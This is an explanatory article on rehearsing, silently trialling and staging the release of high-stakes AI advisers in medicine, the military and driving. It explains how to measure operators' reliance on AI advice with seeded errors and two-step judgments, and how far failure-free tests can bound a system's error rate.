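# Trying high-stakes AI in training and simulation before live use

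## What does it mean to try an AI system in training or simulation first?

Some AI systems give advice that lives depend on, such as what dose a patient should get, whether a radar track is hostile, or how to fly an approach. An organization can first try such a system in a rehearsal, meaning a simulator, a training course or an exercise in which the system's output should affect no real patient, target, flight or customer. It can then run the system silently alongside live work, and after that release it to a few users. These steps should expose the system's failures before anyone gets hurt and show whether its operators, the people who use its output to decide or act, trust it too much or too little.

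*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of this kind at Imperial College London. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient was a mannequin with a working bedside monitor and alarms, and a researcher played the nurse from a script. The doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for the next hour, then saw the doses an AI adviser recommended and chose again. The researchers also asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's recommended doses if they were about to be given automatically. Two of the six recommendations were extreme under- or overdoses. The doctors would have stopped 83% of these unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

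The researchers wrote every recommendation themselves, without an AI, and told the doctors so only afterwards. The doctors and their expertise were real, but the patient, the nurse and the adviser were not, so no patient could come to harm. Festor and colleagues note that the simulation also lacked the competing demands and time pressure of a real unit, and the series of decisions in which one dose changes what the next should be. Fidelity is how closely a rehearsal reproduces the features of live work that affect the result. This simulation reproduced the room with high fidelity but the pressure with low fidelity.

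### From benchmark to full use

Engineers describe longer sequences of tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and reward, starts with tests on stored scenarios and simulator stress tests. Next come replay on a digital twin (a virtual copy of a real installation), a silent trial, a limited release, and full deployment once staff have tested monitoring and rollback. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, describe a similar sequence for machines that act physically. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* gives a medical version that starts with past records, followed by a silent trial, an early study with clinicians, a randomized trial and surveillance.

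Neither engineering sequence has a separate step for rehearsing with operators, and the medical sequence involves clinicians only after the silent trial. The table puts rehearsal earlier because it can be done without live cases, using a mannequin or a mock battle.

| Stage | What is real | What is simulated or missing | Who could come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | The AI system, often past cases | Any effect of its answers | No one |
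| Simulation without people | The AI system, sometimes its production software and hardware | The surroundings and the users | No one, until real hardware joins the loop |
| Rehearsal with operators | The operators, often their equipment | Patients, targets or flights; sometimes the AI itself | Participants, and bystanders if it takes place in a working ward |
| Silent trial | The cases and the incoming data | The system's influence on decisions | No one through its advice; privacy is still at risk |
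| Staged release | Everything, at a few sites or for a few users | Full scale | The people those few users serve |
| Full use | Everything | Nothing | Everyone the system reaches |

An offline benchmark gives the system stored cases and scores the answers. It is inexpensive to run, can be repeated exactly, and catches plain errors of knowledge, but it leaves out the person who has to ask the question and read the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this omission can hide, using ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people in Britain. Three large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), working alone from the full text of each scenario, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group, most of whom used internet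 search or their own knowledge, did better than the people using the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, so the percentages may not hold for current systems, but the loss occurred in the exchange between model and user, which an offline benchmark does not test.

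In a simulation without people, the system acts, a modeled world responds, and the system acts again. Engineers can run many variations this way, including ones too dangerous to stage. But the modeled world is also a source of error. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot arm that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on the real machine, because the simulator idealized the gripper and had no clock jitter. Simulated people can introduce errors too. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the users, the simulated users did better than the human ones, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results.

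In a rehearsal with operators, a real person decides what to do with the system's output. This can reveal misunderstandings and habits of reliance that a score for the system alone would not show. Rehearsal usually cannot supply live data or live pressure, and the number of cases is small (228 in the Imperial study). Hospitals also sometimes hold simulations in working clinical areas for realism, and *Reimagining simulation for quality and safety in healthcare* notes that this creates safety risks.

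In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but its output goes to a log that the people making decisions don't see. Engineers call this shadow mode, and McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" among its other names. Silent trials are good at exposing differences between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that predicts obstructed kidneys in infants, and its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random affected case above a random unaffected one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.) The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After the team corrected for these shifts, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

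The clinicians never saw the predictions, so such a trial cannot show whether they would have believed them or what would have happened if they had. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUC, and relatively few discussed how people would interact with the system. For AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the agent real inputs while blocking every external write and irreversible action. But an agent's later steps often depend on what its earlier ones changed, so the log of its steps probably becomes less realistic the longer the task runs.

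A staged release, called a canary release in software, puts the system's output into real use for a small share of users or sites and expands if the measurements stay acceptable. This stage is the first to show the consequences of following the system's advice, and its operators have something to lose. A small release can easily miss a failure that occurs in one case in a hundred thousand or only under full load. Full use will eventually reveal such failures if someone keeps records. Even then, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other physical machines, points out that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited exposure, cautious use or chance.

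Earlier stages are still needed after a system reaches a later one. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a field trial cannot recover a software timing fault that nobody logged. Simulation is also limited, since it cannot establish how fast a hardware relay responds. The survey on physical machines therefore treats the process as iterative, and failures in the field become new scenarios for the simulator.

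According to Singh and colleagues, any stage of testing shows only that, under listed assumptions, the system had a certain property in the scenarios the testers ran. The result applies to deployment only to the extent that those assumptions hold there. The Imperial study, for example, would show that 38 doctors, given scripted advice and no time pressure, would have stopped 83% of extreme doses. Applying that figure to a busy unit at four in the morning requires assuming that haste and fatigue make little difference.

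### Testing the AI, testing the team, training the operator

The same simulator can be used to test the AI, to test the AI and its operator as a team, or to train the operator. The Imperial study tested the team, or at least the human half of it. It could not show how well an AI chooses doses, because no AI chose them. It would also have been poorly suited to training doctors, because the researchers arranged the recommendations to influence the doctors' trust. They always put a safe recommendation first to establish some trust, and kept most of the recommendations safe to maintain it. Afterwards they explained the deception so that it would not affect the doctors' view of real systems.

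Hospitals already keep some of these purposes apart. In *Simulation-based clinical systems testing for healthcare spaces*, Colman, Doughty and colleagues (2019) describe mock cases that staff run in a new building before it opens, to find hazards such as badly placed equipment. They say the activity is "not to educate", and organizers remind participants that nobody is evaluating them individually. Facilitators keep the medical decisions simple and may skip through the physical examination to save time. These shortcuts make sense for testing a building, but in a test of a doctor with an AI adviser they would remove the doctor's judgment in a hard case, which is what the test is meant to examine.

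Park (2021), in *Deconflicting Exercises and Experimentation Under Global Integration*, separates military exercises, which build readiness against a known standard, from experiments, which explore unknown outcomes. His cautionary example is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American event with 13,500 personnel that was meant to vet a new concept of operations. The opposing force destroyed most of the American side's surface ships within minutes. The organizers then brought the ships back, barred the opposing force from initiating contact, and scripted the ending so that the American side won. Park judges that these changes preserved some training value for the live participants at the expense of the experiment.

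Training and experimentation can also conflict when the outcome is not scripted. In *The Exercise-Experiment (E-E)*, Vogt, Huisingh and Zimmerman (2021) report on a 2019 exercise with Japanese forces that the US Army combined with an experiment on cyber and electronic warfare. They write that an experiment is "safe to fail" but an exercise "must not fail". If troops in an exercise go astray, the controllers steer them back on course and continue, because stopping to redo the action would be poor training. An experimenter, however, needs to control the variables and compare outcomes. In 2019, the experiment's controllers had to prompt the troops again when they did not take the actions the experiment depended on.

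The temptation would be much the same with an AI system under trial. An instructor who knows that the system misreads a certain kind of image may leave those images out so that the class can continue, which makes the session nearly worthless as a test. Testing can also interfere with training. A third of the recommendations in the Imperial study were unsafe, a sensible proportion for an experiment with six cases per doctor. But trainees who saw errors that often could learn to distrust a system that makes far fewer in live use.

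### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for the operator's side comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, which trust influences but does not determine. An operator may trust a system, for example, and still have no time to switch it on.

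Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate distrust with operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

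Matching trust to a system's overall reliability is not enough, and Lee and See add further conditions. Trust has good resolution if it changes in step with the system's capability, and high specificity if it attaches to a particular function at a particular moment rather than to the whole system. Suppose a dosing adviser is right for 95% of ordinary patients but only 50% of those with a damaged heart valve, who make up a tenth of the total. It is then right about 90% of the time. A doctor who expects 90% accuracy from every recommendation is correct about the average but trusts the adviser far too much with the valve patients. For high-stakes work, calibrated trust has to match how reliable the system is in the case at hand.

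In the Imperial study, doctors would have let through 17% of unsafe doses, which looks like over-reliance, or following the system when it is wrong. They would also have stopped 29% of safe doses, which looks like under-reliance, or rejecting the system when it is right. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, however, because no one knows the best dose in sepsis and a doctor can have good reason to refuse a safe one.

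Automation bias is the tendency to favor a machine's output over other evidence, which can lead to over-reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes how people may defer to the machine even when they have contradictory evidence. A single wrong decision does not establish the bias, because the operator may have had no better information.

### The proposal to put AI into training before certification

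In March 2023, two American officers and a civilian researcher applied these ideas to the armed forces in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023). They argued that militaries risked pushing AI into operation too fast and should instead bring each system "into training and other events before full certification". This would familiarize operators with the system and reveal any problems with it.

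Exercises could make operators comfortable with a system, or uncover its faults, without doing both. A unit might grow comfortable with a system over a year of exercises that never test its weak points. Exercises might also uncover so many faults that the operators are unwilling to use the repaired version.

Christianson and colleagues rely mostly on analogy. They draw on research about drivers and on the Boeing 737 MAX, where, by their account, the company trusted the software even though testing had turned up some issues. Their one current military example is the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, where Christianson was about to become vice commander. The wing planned to start by using machine learning to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software, which can take years, and then build towards AI in electronic warfare. The plan is cautious, but the article reports no fault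 that training uncovered and no measurement of trust.

Christianson and colleagues expect early use in training to give operators "confidence" and repetition to solidify the relationship. But more confidence improves calibration only for operators who began with too little. They also report that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car ahead, and that people pay much less attention to the road once an automated driving function is on. To address this danger, they say that trainees must learn the system's limits along with its abilities, and that commanders should monitor the operators as well as the software. However, trainees who have only seen the system succeed know about its limits only from what others have told them.

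The two claims therefore need different evidence. Testing the claim about problems means comparing the faults found in rehearsal with those that first appeared in live use. Testing the claim about familiarity means checking whether training made operators better at telling the system's good advice from its bad. An increase in how readily they use the system would not be enough to show this.

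## How can a rehearsal show whether operators trust the system too much or too little?

The easiest way to learn whether operators trust a system is to ask them. After an exercise, they might rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that the AI is reliable. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, covers a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on it. But the review concludes that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgment. A doctor who rates a dosing adviser 6 out of 7 may doubt it only when its advice is questionable, or may never doubt it at all.

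Trust ratings are also a weak guide to what people do. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI advice, stated trust explained about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. Within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, the relation was negative, clearly so in two. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that the AI invented facts and reasoned shallowly, but they still relied on it heavily. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an automated aid became more reliable over the session for one group and less reliable for another. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but their trust ratings did not change, so a trainer who had only the questionnaires would have missed the adjustment.

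### Recording the judgment twice

Counting how often operators agree with the AI also doesn't show how much they rely on it. If a radar operator and an AI both label a track hostile, the operator may have deferred to the AI or reached the same conclusion alone. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) address this with a procedure from research on human advice. The operator first studies the case without the AI and records a judgment and a confidence rating. The operator then sees the AI's advice and records a final judgment, which may be the same as the first. This procedure has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found some version of it in 20.

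Some of the advice in a rehearsal has to be wrong, and a system good enough to rehearse with may not err often enough by itself. Organizers therefore add seeded errors, which are wrong outputs placed deliberately to see whether operators catch them. They can invent these errors, as the researchers did in the intensive care simulation, or collect cases the system really got wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did. Their AI, which judged whether hotel reviews were fake, was right 86% of the time, but they chose the 16 reviews for each participant so that it was wrong on eight. Real errors seem better where enough exist, because an invented error may be much easier or harder to spot than any the system would produce.

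An operator must also have some chance of spotting the error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern a person might recognize, from random ones, which nobody can tell apart from correct advice. Organizers should therefore check beforehand whether competent people working alone get each seeded case right.

A rehearsal needs a comparison group of operators who handle the cases without AI. The first judgments in the two-step procedure, made before operators see the AI's advice, are an imperfect substitute because people who know that advice is coming may put less effort into them. Having to commit to an answer may also change how people treat the advice, a possibility that *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* raises about its own results. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that make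 people think before they accept an AI's answer, among the few interventions that improved reliance. The two-step procedure resembles such a design, so it could easily make operators more careful than they would be on a ward where the AI's score is on the screen from the start. A rehearsal can check for this by showing some operators the advice immediately, as in live work, and comparing their accuracy with that of the unaided group.

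### Three measures of reliance

When the judgment is a number, such as a dose, researchers can calculate how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A doctor who first chooses 10 units, sees a recommendation of 20 and settles on 15 has a weight of advice of 0.5, having moved halfway to the recommendation. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The score is undefined when the first choice equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. A doctor who moves from 19 units to 20 also scores 1, although the change is trivial. The score doesn't reflect whether the advice was good, so organizers have to average it separately over the sound recommendations and the seeded errors. A doctor who scores 0.5 on both is moving, on average, halfway toward the advice whether it is right or wrong.

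For judgments that are simply right or wrong, Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios:

relative AI reliance = (cases where the AI was right, the operator was first wrong, and the operator switched) / (all cases where the AI was right and the operator was first wrong)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the AI was wrong, the operator was first right, and the operator held firm) / (all cases where the AI was wrong and the operator was first right)

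Low relative AI reliance suggests that an operator relies on the system too little, and low relative self-reliance suggests that they rely on it too much. Both ratios leave out cases in which the AI confirmed the operator's first judgment, because nobody can tell whether the operator then relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Either ratio is easy to raise by lowering the other. An operator who always obeys the AI scores 100% for accepting good advice and 0% for rejecting bad advice, and one who always ignores it scores 0% and 100%. Someone who switches in 70% of disagreements, chosen at random, scores 70% and 30%. All three pairs add up to 100%, so only a sum above 100% suggests that the operator accepts good advice more often than bad. Even then, part of the difference may come from self-doubt, because people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers and may give them up more readily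 whatever the AI recommends.

The experiment with hotel reviews shows why this comparison matters. Among participants who saw only the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. In other words, they accepted right advice 30% of the time and gave up correct judgments for wrong advice 28% of the time, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless read the 72% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, did modestly better, accepting right advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 in the first group and 4.40 in the second, so a questionnaire would have shown almost no change.

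In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. A vendor who published only the first result could present the explanations as a clear success.

### A worked example

Suppose operators judge 200 yes-or-no cases, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The AI is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40. Working alone, the operators are right in 120 of the cases the AI gets right and in 30 of the cases it gets wrong. After seeing the advice, they keep every judgment that matches it.

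In the 160 cases where the AI is right, the operators start with 40 errors and correct 30 of them, so their relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 75%. In the 40 cases where the AI is wrong, they start with 30 correct judgments and keep only 12, so their relative self-reliance is 12/30, or 40%.

| | AI right (160 cases) | AI wrong (40 cases) | All 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators right alone | 120 (75%) | 30 (75%) | 150 (75%) |
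| Operators right with the AI | 150 (94%) | 12 (30%) | 162 (81%) |

Overall accuracy has risen from 75% to 81%, and a hospital or squadron that looked only at the right-hand column would see only an improvement. But accuracy has fallen from 75% to 30% in the cases where the operators were supposed to act as a safeguard.

Other summary figures are no more alarming. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. Here it is 48 out of 70, or 69%, which either a sensible or a gullible operator could produce. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the operator and AI together outperform either alone. The team in the example meets that standard, because it scored 81%, compared with 75% for the operators alone and 80% for the AI alone. Yet operators who copied the AI every time would have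 scored 80%, so their own judgment added only one percentage point. If they had chosen correctly in every disagreement, they would have scored 95%.

Operators can't be expected to reach 95%, because in some cases the evidence won't show whether the human or the AI is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests a fairer upper limit, which is the score an ideal decision-maker would get by making the best use of the human's first judgment and the AI's recommendation. Calculating this score also requires a record of the first judgment.

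The operators' overall accuracy rises further if the AI improves, even if they behave exactly as before. Suppose the AI is wrong in only 5% of cases. In 1,000 cases, it is right 950 times, and the operators end up right in about 891 of those. It is wrong 50 times, and they end up right in 15 of those. Their overall accuracy is now about 91%, but it is still 30% in the cases where the AI is wrong.

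At this error rate, the advice corrects about eight wrong judgments for every correct one it makes wrong. The system is therefore worth having if all mistakes are equally serious, but not if the corrected mistakes are mostly needless check-ups and the new ones are mostly missed emergencies.

The operators would probably behave differently, too. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, summarizes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with an AI's help. People's final answers matched the AI's predictions about 75% of the time when the experimenters said it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when they said it was 95% accurate. If operators react the same way, they will be less likely to resist a better system's remaining errors.

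### The nursing study and Joint Activity Testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, measured this effect in a task closer to high-stakes work. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. Every case showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The four conditions were no AI, an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and they did well if they were more concerned about patients who were heading for an emergency than about the others.

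In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the three researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well participants separated emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. For example, if unaided participants rated emergencies three points higher than other patients, a 100% loss would be a three-point shift in the wrong direction, enough to make an emergency look like a routine case.

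Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo thought it had overwhelmed everything else. Annotations might have more influence in a different design. But the result fits *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

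The algorithm and the participants had different weaknesses, and the algorithm struggled with some cases that people without AI found easy. In those cases, its misleading predictions led participants to misjudge patients whom they would have judged correctly alone, just as the operators in the worked example lost 18 of their 30 correct judgments. Morey and colleagues believe that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and that they were not simply making less effort. This explanation is harder to establish than the drop in performance, but an organization deciding whether to use the tool would have to deal with the drop whatever its cause.

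The researchers call their method Joint Activity Testing, which Morey and Rayo describe in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* as a way to evaluate people and machines together as the challenge to them increases. The testers choose a measure of challenge, such as how misleading the AI is in each case, and a measure of performance, such as how well people's concern matches the patient's condition. They select cases ranging from ones where the AI excels to ones where it fails, and plot performance against challenge. A gentle slope means that people cope as the AI gets worse. Ohio State University's page for companies interested in the method, also titled *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, calls a sudden drop brittleness.

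The slope is more informative than an average, and it does not depend on how many easy cases the testers included. The researchers also want to extrapolate from it to situations they did not test, which is more doubtful. Ten cases can support only a rough curve, and a new kind of failure, such as a prediction attached to the wrong patient, may not fit it at all. The researchers warn that no test before deployment can cover every situation and that fixing the faults it finds is not enough. They would prefer evaluations that help professionals recognize and recover from unforeseen AI failures.

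The developers of Joint Activity Testing admit that it is slow and expensive compared with scoring an algorithm automatically. Testers need people from the right profession, cases with known outcomes and some skill in experimental design. *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies*, by Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues, discusses 11 major decisions about method in such an evaluation. The laboratory's projects usually have 20 to 30 participants, but it could recruit 462 for the nursing study because enrollment was tied to a course activity. Its members are writing software and a simplified guide so that others can run the tests earlier in development, when changing the system is still affordable.

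Recruiting from a course also meant that about 97% of the participants were students, mostly undergraduates. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how nurses in general would respond. Other evidence on experience is mixed. A small simulation in breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that radiology residents with more training were far less prone to automation bias. Tajima cites a study of 223 physicians and nurses judging wounds, in which those with longer work experience tended to be more resistant to wrong recommendations, though such recommendations still made the group as a whole less accurate. Morey and colleagues argue that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

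Practicing nurses would most likely also do worse with misleading predictions, though perhaps by less than 96% to 120%. They could also walk over to the bed or ask a colleague, which participants looking at a chart could not do. But a night shift with several patients leaves less time to study each display, which could make the effect larger. The large sample does not resolve these uncertainties, and it does not add to the variety of errors because everyone reviewed only ten cases. Studies in this area often lack professionals. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices.

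### How many errors to seed

Relative self-reliance can be calculated only from cases in which the AI is wrong and the operator was initially right. If the AI errs in 5% of cases and operators alone are right three-quarters of the time, 100 cases will include about four of these. Even the 30 in the worked example give an imprecise estimate. If operators keep their correct answer in 12 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. With 40 out of 100, the range is about 31% to 50%. Both ranges are somewhat too narrow, because several answers from one person are less informative than the same number from different people.

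If twenty operators each see seven seeded errors, roughly 105 of their 140 responses to those errors would be usable. Each operator has to work through 35 cases if a fifth of them contain seeded errors, or 14 if half do. But with half, operators who notice how frequent the errors are may rely on the system less than they would in ordinary work.

How well operators notice an AI's errors depends on whether anyone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss puzzles in science, logic and probability with a language model that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were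 38% and 48%. The participants in the first experiment were undergraduates, and the puzzles were hard: an earlier group had answered only 47% correctly. Professionals with a patient or an instrument panel in front of them should find errors easier to recognize. Still, the experiment suggests that organizers can plant many errors in a rehearsal without making people much more suspicious, as long as they withhold the answers until the end.

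But trainees need prompt feedback, so an organization that also wants to teach could run the measured cases first and then review them as lessons. It could also show one group of operators few AI errors and another group many. If relative self-reliance is about the same in both groups, the error rate probably hasn't distorted the result. If the group shown few errors resists them less often, its figure is the better guide to live use, even if it is imprecise.

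The average accuracy from a session with extra errors also needs adjusting before it is quoted. In the hotel review experiment, people using the AI were right only 54% to 56% of the time, but the AI was right in only half of the chosen reviews, against 86% normally. To estimate accuracy in live use, evaluators can measure people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, then weight each figure by how often those cases are likely to occur. In the worked example, this means multiplying 94% by the share of cases where the AI is right and 30% by the share where it is wrong, then adding the results. The calculation assumes that operators treat each piece of advice the same way when errors are rare, and their reliance may still change after launch.

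### Whether to warn the participants

A general warning that some advice may be wrong seems to have little effect on the test, so organizers can be reasonably honest without ruining the measurement. Jones and colleagues' consent form disclosed that the study involved some deception, yet people without feedback kept following the always-wrong model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by erroneous advice. These findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a briefing will protect operators in live work.

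Operators who know that exactly seven of the 35 recommendations are wrong will search for seven errors, and after finding the seventh they may accept everything else. It seems best to give them the same description of the system's accuracy and limits that they would receive in live use, and to add that the session may include faulty advice. The number and position of the errors can stay secret until afterwards. The stated accuracy matters because the speed-dating experiment suggests that people rely more on an AI when they believe it is more accurate. If operators will be told in live use that the system is 95% accurate but are told 80% in the rehearsal, the rehearsal will measure their reliance on a system they believe is less trustworthy.

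After the rehearsal, the organizers should go through every seeded error with the participants, so that no nurse leaves believing that a deteriorating patient was stable because the screen showed it. Debriefed operators will expect traps in the next rehearsal, so later sessions need new cases and preferably some first-time participants.

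## How much can a rehearsal without failures prove?

Seeding errors tests how operators respond when a system fails, but not how often the system will fail by itself. To measure that, an organization has to count the failures that weren't seeded, and many exercises will have none. How much such an exercise proves depends largely on how many decisions it included.

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of its decisions. One decision is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent decisions are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

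chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the system fails on average once in 10,000 decisions and the exercise includes 2,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^2,000, or about 18%. More than four in five such exercises would end without a failure.

The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean exercise. By convention, the bound is the rate p at which n trials would all succeed only one time in twenty, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean decisions the bound is 1%, so the system may be flawless, but it could also fail about 100 times in its first 10,000 live decisions.

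| Clean decisions | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 failure would have appeared | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 live decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 1% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 18% | 0.15% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 1 |

If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting the 1% claim takes about 470 decisions. After a repair, the count strictly starts again from zero, because the repaired system is a different system and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

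### How exercises break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of conditions as live work. Suppose ten crews each run the same 30 scenarios with an AI adviser, and all 300 decisions are made without a failure. If the adviser's failures depend on the scenario, the crews have tested 30 situations ten times each, and the bound is nearer 10% than 1%.

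The mix of conditions in a rehearsal usually differs from live use too, because instructors choose scenarios for what they teach. For example, Kwong and colleagues' kidney model failed on new images, and no number of trials without failures on old images would have revealed this.

The formula also counts only the failures that observers notice. If they miss half of them, the failure rate could be as high as about 2% even after 300 decisions with no observed failures.

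### The driving example

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to autonomous cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

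A fleet could easily fail this test without being dangerous. At the human rate there would be about three deaths in 275 million miles, so cars as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of finishing with none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the improvement, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Showing the same improvement in injuries, which are much more common, would take 161 million miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

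*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this treats the car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and the author would ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a system has a fault causing failures in 1% of decisions, and expect no failures without the fault. After 300 clean decisions, the chance of the fault falls to about 5%. If they start at 10%, it falls to about 0.5%. The same exercise therefore supports a much stronger claim about a system that engineers already trusted, provided they had good reason to. The author agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

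A decade later, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has driven almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 3 crashes compared with 58. The company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

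Independent research supports the general finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo’s cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is now strong, but it came from driving without a human behind the wheel, when any failure could already hurt someone. We can also learn little from it about unusual situations. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company opened freeway rides to Californian passengers in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. It paused them in May 2026 over incidents in construction zones, made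 corrections and gradually resumed from late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Six days later, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing this and an incident involving Highway Patrol cars.

Waymo has also recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* calls this the fleet's sixth recall and lists earlier ones over flooded roads and stopped school buses.

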